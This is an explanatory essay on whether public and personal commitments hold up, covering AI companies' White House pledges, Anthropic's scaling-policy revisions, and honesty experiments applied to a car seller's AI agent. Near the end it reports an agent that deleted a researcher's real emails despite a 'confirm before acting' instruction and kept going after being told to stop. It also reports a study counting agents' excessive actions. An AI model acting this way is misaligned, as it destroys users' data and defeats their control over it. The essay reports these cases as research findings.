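Outsiders can compare a company's public promise with what it later does if the promise is specific enough. In July 2023, seven AI companies made eight voluntary commitments to the White House, including testing models for dangerous abilities and reporting their limitations. Eight more companies signed that September, and Apple signed in July 2024.

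Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, split the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, such as whether a company has a programme to detect threats from insiders. They looked for evidence published by the companies themselves by the end of 2024. Two of the researchers separately scored all 480 company-indicator pairs, and the whole team settled the disagreements. The two agreed on 76% of the scores, but two people awarding points at random at the study's average rate would agree on about half.

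The average company scored 53%. OpenAI scored highest at 83%, followed by Anthropic at 80%, and Apple scored lowest at 13%. The seven original signatories averaged 69%, compared with 45% for those that signed in September. Companies did worst on protecting their model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, averaging 17%, and 11 of the 16 scored zero.

Wang and colleagues gave a zero when they found too little public evidence, so the average does not show a prediction gap of 47 points. The companies had promised to publish information for only one of the eight commitments, and they may have good reason not to disclose how they guard their model weights. Other scores were generous. Companies averaged 92% on labelling AI-generated sound and images, partly because those that made no such models received full marks.

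Several promises were also too vague for a company to break. For instance, the companies agreed to "commit generally to empowering trust and safety teams" without saying what that would involve. The commitments applied only to models more powerful than existing ones, so they may not have bound a company that released no such model. And a high score doesn't show that a promise changed what a company did, since the company might have tested its models anyway.

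### Anthropic's promise to pause

In September 2023 Anthropic (2023) published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which set rules for AI models that could cause catastrophes such as thousands of deaths. The policy defined a series of safety levels, with stricter protections for more dangerous models. Anthropic committed to "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" whenever its ability to build them exceeded its ability to protect them. It also promised to manage its finances so that it could afford a pause. Anthropic's *Responsible Capability Scaling*, a response to the British government's proposals, calls the commitment to pause or delay perhaps the most notable aspect of the policy.

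In 2023, Anthropic had already ruled out treating a model as less risky just because other companies' models were dangerous too. It could imagine substantially loosening the rules only in an "extreme emergency", for example if a rogue state was about to cause a global catastrophe. It expected most changes to the policy to be incremental.

Anthropic broadened the exception in October 2024, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund from the research organisation GovAI. The company now said that it might lower its safeguards if any other developer was about to pass one of Anthropic's danger thresholds without equivalent protections. In the May version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), Anthropic puts this exception in a footnote, while it still promises in the main text to pause training if security falls behind.

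On February 24, 2026, Anthropic dropped its general commitment to pause. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) separates what the company will do regardless of its competitors from what it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic still promises to delay its most capable models if it has a clear lead and can't yet make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. It also promises to delay them if all its relevant competitors can make such an argument and it has not matched their precautions.

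The version history that Anthropic (2026) keeps online shows that the company tightened some limits while it loosened others.

| Version | Loosened or removed | Tightened or added |
|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | Routine tests every six months instead of three; broader exception for competitors | A danger threshold for AI that speeds up AI research |
| March 2025 | Promise to define tests for the next safety level in advance | A threshold for AI that helps state weapons programmes |
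| May 2025 | Protection against theft by sophisticated insiders | – |
| February 2026 | Commitment to pause; commitment to security against state-backed thieves | Regular public risk reports and safety goals |
| April 2026 | – | An outside trust may request external reviews and approves the reviewers |

Some of the loosening could be an attempt to fix flawed rules rather than a lapse. In 2024 Anthropic reported that it had finished a round of tests three days past its three-month deadline, and said the delay had improved them. It then extended the deadline to avoid rushed tests. That reason may be sound, but the company still changed the rule soon after breaking it. Outsiders can judge for themselves because Anthropic recorded both the missed deadline and the change, whereas they would have no such record if a car seller deleted a rule from a phone.

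### Why did the company change its mind?

Anthropic (2026) gave three main reasons for its new policy. First, its danger thresholds had turned out to be "far more ambiguous than we anticipated". Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the tests didn't show that it was high. A long laboratory trial was also inconclusive. Second, governments had moved slowly on AI safety. Third, one company might be unable to meet the strictest requirements alone, since a report by the research organisation RAND described security against the most capable state attackers as "currently not possible".

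These reasons rest on Anthropic's argument that if a careful company paused while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace and the careful company could no longer do useful safety research. Anthropic accepts that this situation "has not yet arisen". Firstpost reports that it also cited "heightened competition" in a statement to Business Insider.

Some of the hopes of 2023 came true. Anthropic says the policy pushed it to build better safeguards, which it activated in May 2025 at a reasonable cost. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar policies within months of the first version.

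Critics objected that people had relied on the promise. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger thezvi argues that Anthropic broke important promises and made future cooperation harder, though he thinks announcing this in advance is better than breaking them silently. He quotes Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic researcher, who had earlier told a critic that the conditions for pausing were "very clear". He also quotes Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, as saying that Anthropic employees told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company.

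Hubinger replied that he had described the limits the policy set and had not said that they would never change. Habryka thinks that the old policy was unworkable and that Anthropic was right to abandon it, but that people should still hold the company accountable.

Williams and Freund disliked the change at first but became more positive. They argue that if Anthropic had kept the promise and relied on its exception for competitors, it would have had a reason to understate how much risk its own models added. They still think dropping the promise makes the company more likely to release models with unacceptable risks, and they worry that other companies will use the decision as an excuse.

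### Was it a forecasting error?

A broken or revised commitment does not by itself show that the people who made it mispredicted their own conduct. They may never have meant to keep it, they may have learned something new, or their competitors may have changed the situation. A kept commitment is also weak evidence of accurate prediction if the circumstances it was meant for never arose.

By Anthropic's account, the conditions for a pause had not arisen. It put the stronger safeguards in place in 2025 without having to stop. In February 2026 it judged that its newest model, Claude Opus 4.6, had not crossed the next threshold for automating AI research, although it found this increasingly hard to rule out. Nobody knows whether the company would have paused if the conditions had been met. Anthropic wrongly predicted that the rule would still be in place, a prediction like the car seller's guess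 about whether a disclosure rule will last three weeks. Its forecast of mostly incremental changes was right by a simple count. Of the seven revisions it made to the policy between October 2024 and May 2026, Anthropic described only the one that removed the pause as a comprehensive rewrite.

Showing that the promise was insincere would require evidence that the people who made it already expected to break it. Anthropic benefited from seeming firmly committed, as thezvi stresses, but this shows only that it had a motive to be insincere. The money and effort it spent on safeguards are only weak evidence of sincerity, because a company might want good safeguards without ever being willing to pause.

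Forecasts from the time are better evidence. According to thezvi, Hubinger predicted a substantial chance that the commitments would one day force Anthropic to pause. Habryka set up a prediction market on the question, and by April 2026 the chance stood at about 0%. Hubinger's forecast looks sincere but too high. Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on the new policy but joined Anthropic after the original promise, had described to Habryka a weaker kind of commitment. People in the same company apparently expected different things, so it may be misleading to speak of a single Anthropic prediction.

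New information explains part of the change. Anthropic could not have known in 2023 how slowly governments would act. Sam Bowman, another Anthropic researcher whom thezvi quotes, says, "We misjudged what the environment would look like at this point", which is an error in predicting the world rather than the company's own conduct. The ambiguous tests were less of a surprise, since Anthropic had warned in 2023 that such tests were fundamentally difficult and that higher safety levels might require research breakthroughs.

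Competition explains less than it seems to, because the original policy already took a race between companies into account. Its only exception was for an extreme emergency, and Anthropic did not say that one had occurred. The company's view of how it should respond to ordinary competitors changed, and it had begun to change by October 2024, 13 months after the promise. This change is the best evidence that people at Anthropic mispredicted their own conduct.

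It is still unclear what Anthropic would have predicted in 2023 if it had known everything about 2026 except its own decision. If it would still have expected to pause, it misjudged itself, but if it would have expected to drop the promise, it misjudged only how circumstances would change. The wording of the 2023 policy suggests that Anthropic would have expected to pause. But Anthropic also wrote the policy to influence other companies and governments, so it may express an ideal instead of a forecast.

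People can also mispredict their conduct without behaving worse than they expected. Habryka thinks Anthropic should stop building more capable models, but he believes pausing merely because of the policy would have been a mistake. Someone who agrees with him could conclude that the company predicted its conduct wrongly but was still right to change course.

Some outsiders may have predicted Anthropic's conduct better than its own staff did. Williams and Freund say they had already thought a pause unlikely. But they wrote this after the change, when it was easy to remember having been sceptical.

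## What makes advance limits more accurate or harder to abandon?

The best-tested remedies are to base a forecast on what other people do, and to promise a specific act instead of honesty in general. The first is meant to make the forecast more accurate, and the second to make the limit harder to abandon. If a seller correctly predicts that they will drop their disclosure rule in three weeks, the buyer still gets a bad gearbox. If the seller can't drop the rule, the forecast hardly matters. Researchers have tested most remedies only on people acting for themselves rather than delegating, and at least one that sounded sensible made people greedier.

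### Looking at what other people do

Dunning (2013), in *The paradox of knowing*, advises people to spend less time predicting what they will do and to ask what others are likely to do. He draws on studies he ran with Nicholas Epley (published in 2000 and 2006) and other colleagues. In one, 90% of the eligible students in a psychology class said they would vote in a US presidential election. They then told another student a little about themselves, such as how interested they were in the result, and those students predicted that 67% would vote. Turnout was 61%, so the students' predictions about themselves were off by 29 percentage points and the other students' predictions by six.

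A forecast can be right for a group without showing which members will act. Even at the individual level, people in one of the voting studies predicted their own behavior only slightly better than peers who knew five facts about them. People's predictions about themselves had a correlation of 0.51 with what they did, where 1 would be a perfect match, compared with 0.48 for the peers' predictions.

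Part of the reason is that people use different evidence to predict their own behavior than to predict other people's. Dunning and Erik Helzer found that students predicted their own exam marks from the mark they were aiming for, but predicted other students' marks from past results, which were a better guide. A car seller could likewise recall whether they mentioned the faults in the last few things they sold.

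People also recognize that a situation affects others but expect it not to affect them. Students in another study said they would be about 90% likely to help pick up a spilled jigsaw puzzle, whether they were alone or in a group of three. They thought 72% of other students would help when alone and 50% would in a group. The real figures were 50% and 23%. Their estimates for others were much too high, but the 22-point drop they expected was close to the real drop of 27. So a seller may learn more from comparing estimates of how many sellers would mention the gearbox to a buyer in the driveway and how many would tell an agent to mention it.

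This method works badly in unfamiliar situations, as the Dutch students' guesses about the misleading message showed. Few people have watched others set up a bargaining agent. Measured rates, such as the shares of people who gave honest instructions in the die-roll experiments, would be a better starting point than guesses. But those rates come from a task that paid only a few cents, and nobody appears to have tested whether seeing such rates improves people's forecasts.

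### Imagining the moment in detail

A seller could also rehearse the tempting moment. When FeldmanHall and colleagues made their imaginary shock task more lifelike, people's answers came closer to what others had actually done. But having people list obstacles did not help in Poon and colleagues' study, and Bø and Sjåstad's attempt to correct forecasts of cheating had almost no effect.

Rehearsal could even make a forecast worse. Teper attributes exaggerated forecasts of emotion partly to focalism, the habit of concentrating on one future event and leaving out everything else happening at the time. A seller who pictures only the buyer's face will probably overestimate how ashamed they would feel. A more useful rehearsal would include the insurance bill, the three weeks without a sale, and the fact that the agent writes the message. The most realistic rehearsal would use the real set-up screen,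 since the seller may be most tempted while choosing the settings.

### Writing down what is fair

Morvinski, Saccardo and Amir (2023) tested whether people take less for themselves if they first state what they deserve. In the first experiment in *Mis-Nudging Morality*, 82 students earned $0.25 for listening to an unpleasant noise for 67 seconds and counting the bell rings in it. They then did the same for 285 seconds without knowing the pay. Afterwards each student went alone into a small office with a bowl containing $10 in quarters and a note inviting them to take what they thought they had earned.

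At the pay rate for the short task, the long one was worth about $1.06. Students who went straight to the bowl took an average of $1.03, while those who had first written down what they should get took $2.35.

Their written figures averaged $3.65, so they took less than they had written once they faced the bowl, but not by enough. The researchers suggest that people who name a sum in the abstract overlook how guilty they would feel taking it, and then use that sum as a guide. Students who took more did not report feeling guiltier. In another experiment, people who thought about the amount without writing it down took no more than usual.

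Few people predicted this result. When the researchers described the procedure to 200 people online, 75% expected the written statement to be better at stopping someone from taking too much, as did 37 of 40 MBA students.

Two later experiments, with 220 and 300 students, added a more realistic version in which people stated the amount by selecting coins on a screen one at a time.

| Setting | Went straight to the money | Wrote an amount first | Selected coins first |
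|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory | $1.21 | $2.46 | $1.99 |
| Online | $2.13 | $3.89 | $2.70 |

People who selected coins did not take significantly more than those who went straight to the money, but they did not take less either, so the more realistic task removed most of the harm without helping. There was also little greed to prevent in the first experiment, because students who stated nothing already paid themselves fairly.

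Because fair pay is a matter of opinion, people can persuade themselves that a higher amount is fair. A seller can similarly justify disclosing less when the question in an app is "How much detail does a buyer deserve?" This is much harder when the question is "Does the car have any faults you know of?"

### Expecting to be tempted

*Anticipating and Resisting the Temptation to Behave Unethically* (Sheldon and Fishbach, 2015) treats honesty as a problem of self-control, like keeping to a diet. Scientific American's *Why Honest People Do Dishonest Things* describes their first experiment, in which 196 business students negotiated the sale of historic homes. The sellers would deal only with someone who planned to preserve the buildings. The buyers' side was told to conceal that their client planned to demolish the homes.

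Beforehand, half of the students wrote about a time when they felt tempted to bend the rules, and the others wrote about a time when a back-up plan had helped them. On the buying side, 45% of the first group lied, compared with 67% of the second. If the two groups were equal in size, each had about 49 people, and the 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from roughly 3 to 41 percentage points. These students were also acting as agents under orders to deceive, while the car seller gives the orders.

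According to Sheldon and Fishbach, expecting temptation helped only when people also recognised a conflict, for example because they considered several decisions together or felt closely connected to their future selves. ScienceBlog's *Anticipating temptation may reduce unethical behavior* describes an experiment in which 75 students flipped a coin to decide whether they would proofread short or long passages. Some read that a person's values stay stable, others that they can change within months. Only those who had written about temptation and read that values are stable reported coin flips consistent with chance.

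With about 19 students in each of four groups, the study was too small to show that any group was entirely honest. No independent team appears to have repeated it. The Ten Commandments study also used a brief writing task to reduce cheating, and a large replication of it failed, which is a reason for caution about this result.

If the finding holds, people who set up an agent get half of what they need. Writing one rule for every buyer covers many decisions at once, which should make the conflict easier to see than answering a single buyer's question in person. A quarter of the people who wrote rules for the die rolls still asked for false reports, but nobody had prompted them to expect temptation, which is the other half.

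### Promising something specific

Janis Zickfeld of Aarhus University and colleagues ran a much larger test, with about 21,500 participants in the United Kingdom and the United States. Participants earned money on a sorting task and then declared their income, on which they owed 35% tax (Young, 2025, *Do honesty oaths really make us behave honestly?*). They could lie without penalty. Some took one of 21 honesty oaths, and a control group took none.

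The most effective oath was a promise to "provide honest income when reporting my final income from the sorting task". The share of tax lost was 11.6% with this oath and 21% without one. IESE Insight's *Honesty oaths can help companies curb dishonest behavior* reports an effect of 8.5 percentage points for this oath, slightly less than the 9.4-point difference between those figures. It reports an average effect of 3.9 points across all the oaths. The second most effective oath stated that misreporting income was forbidden.

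Eleven of the oaths made no difference. Many of these appealed to character or to a vague social duty, with lines such as "I am an honest person" and "Honesty fosters trust in society". Others warned people about guilt or damage to their self-image. The researchers think specific wording works because it leaves people less room to justify a lie to themselves.

Typing out the most effective oath worked better than ticking a box beside it. Oaths taken just before the declaration did slightly better than those taken before the sorting task, but the difference was not statistically significant. The lack of a clear timing effect is mildly encouraging for limits set in advance, although the car seller's promise would have to last for weeks.

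Köbis and colleagues had people write instructions for human and machine agents in almost the same tax game. No published study appears to have added the oath that worked best to this experiment to test whether it also makes instructions more honest.

### Who wants to be bound?

A commitment device does little good if the people who most need one avoid it. Saccardo and Serra-Garcia (2023) studied this in *Enabling or Limiting Cognitive Flexibility?* with 9,323 people who advised a client on which of two products to choose. Advisers earned a 15-cent commission for recommending a particular product and saw some evidence about which product was better. When the evidence favored the other product, recommending the one with the commission cost the client 13 or 20 cents on average, depending on the evidence.

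Advisers gave more honest advice if they saw the evidence before they learned which product paid the commission. When choosing the order cost money, 30% paid to see the evidence first and 41% paid to see the commission first. Those who preferred to see the evidence first had behaved more ethically in a separate task.

The order itself affected what advisers recommended. Among advisers who got the order they wanted, those who had asked to see the commission first were 19 to 20 percentage points more likely than the others to recommend the product that paid it. The gap disappeared among advisers who got the opposite of the order they wanted.

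An optional lock on an agent's honesty settings might therefore attract mainly sellers who would have been honest anyway, while a default lock would reach more of those who would not. The result also suggests that a selling app could ask about faults before it estimates the car's price in perfect condition.

### Do standing rules control an AI agent better?

*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* tested advance rules with 113 people who had no professional software background. They supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which exceeded the user's request. Some people approved or refused each action, some had an automatic reviewer, and some set standing rules of "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending information, deleting things and reading private data.

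The standing rules did worst. People who used them blocked 20 percentage points less overreach than those who judged every action, and 14.5 points less than the automatic reviewer. The 35 people in this group wrote four rules each, but most of the rules settled nothing in advance, since 114 of the 140 were set to "ask". The agent attempted 245 excessive actions in this group and completed 148, 133 of them with the user's approval.

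A car seller who chooses "ask me" for questions about faults similarly puts off the decision until the last buyer is waiting. However, the experiment measured an agent's overreach, and the users had nothing to gain from a lie. It also can't show how well "never" rules work, because so few people used them.

A prohibition also needs enforcement. The same paper mentions a safety researcher who told an agent to "confirm before acting". The agent started deleting messages from her real inbox anyway and continued after she told it to stop.

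The best evidence on honesty with AI comes from Köbis and colleagues, whose results favour explicit rules over vague goals and specific prohibitions over general appeals. They say the most effective prohibition was also the least scalable of their methods.

Giving people an easy way to avoid delegating could also help. About half of the participants in the second experiment reported their own die rolls when they had the choice. If those people were as honest as the control group, where 95% were honest, and everyone else used a goal dial, overall honesty would be about 55%, compared with 15% if everyone had to use the dial. The people who still used the dial would be no more honest than before.

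Nobody appears to have tested whether a delay, a second person's approval or a record of changes keeps an agent's instructions honest. Extra time to think may achieve little. *Does Honesty Require Time?* repeated an experiment in which time pressure had seemed to increase cheating among 72 people. With 428 people it did not, and the results were about 16 times more likely if time pressure had no effect than if it had one, though the repeat departed from the original procedure in one important way. A day's wait may still help if the buyer has gone or the seller's mood has changed by then.

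The effect of the two objectors in Palermo indirectly supports involving a second person, who should have nothing to gain from the sale. Sellers who remember their past conduct too favorably could check a record of changes to see how often they had loosened a rule.

| Remedy | Aim | Evidence | Tested with AI agents? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estimate what others would do | Prediction | Good in familiar situations | No |
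| Imagine the moment realistically | Prediction | Mixed | No |
| Expect temptation | Conduct | Promising, but from small experiments | No |
| Promise a specific act | Conduct | Strong, from a very large experiment | No |
| Write down what one deserves | Conduct | Backfired | No |
| See the facts before one's own reward | Conduct | Good | No |
| Explicit rules in place of a vague goal | Conduct | Large effect on dice reports | Yes |
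| Specific prohibition for the agent | Agent's compliance | Best of several guardrails | Yes |
| Easy option not to delegate | Conduct | About half use it; benefit only estimated | Partly |
| Standing rules in place of approvals | Control of the agent | Worse, because most people chose "ask" | Yes, for overreach only |
| Delay before loosening | Conduct | Weak | No |
| Second person's approval | Conduct | Indirect | No |
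| Record of changes | Both | None | No |

### When the limit is wrong

A limit that is hard to abandon is also hard to correct. In the common-fund game, people whose agents followed fixed instructions often narrowly missed the target because they could not step in. In the car sale, an agent locked into telling every buyer that the gearbox slips would misinform later buyers if a mechanic repaired it in the second week.

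Whether a lock is worth having depends on how often people have a good reason to loosen the limit. Let q be the share of attempts that are justified, L the harm done when an unjustified attempt succeeds, and C the cost of blocking a justified one. Blocking every attempt does less harm than allowing every attempt if:

(1 − q)L > qC

Suppose a hidden fault costs the buyer $1,500 and a blocked correction costs the seller $300. Having the lock does less harm than not having it unless more than about 83% of attempts to override it are justified. But a seller who considers only their own money has little reason to accept the lock, because the buyer bears the cost of hidden faults.

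Designers can reduce C while keeping the limit. They could let sellers tighten a rule immediately but make them wait a day to loosen it. They could also tie the rule to a list of known faults, so that sellers update the list after a repair and the ban on denying faults stays in place. A seller might still delete an unrepaired fault, which is a reason to apply the one-day wait to deletions too.

### Setting up the car sale again

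In the original set-up, the seller could turn a dial towards profit and never mention the gearbox. Three changes would make that harder.

Before showing any price, the app could ask the seller to estimate how many of 100 sellers with a slipping gearbox would still disclose it after three weeks without a sale. A seller who answers 60 has little reason to be 99% sure that they would still disclose it themselves, and more reason to accept a rule they can't delete on impulse.

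Next, the seller lists the car's known faults and types a specific promise: "I will tell every buyer that the gearbox slips on cold mornings." The app puts the fault in the listing and does not allow the agent to deny it. The seller can still bargain as hard as they like over the price, or turn the agent off and answer the messages themselves.

The last change is that the seller can remove the fault from the list only after a day's wait and with the approval of a friend named at the start. If a mechanic has repaired the gearbox, the friend looks at the invoice and agrees. If nothing has changed except that a buyer has offered $7,000 for a car with a sound gearbox, the seller has to explain to the friend why the fault should be removed.
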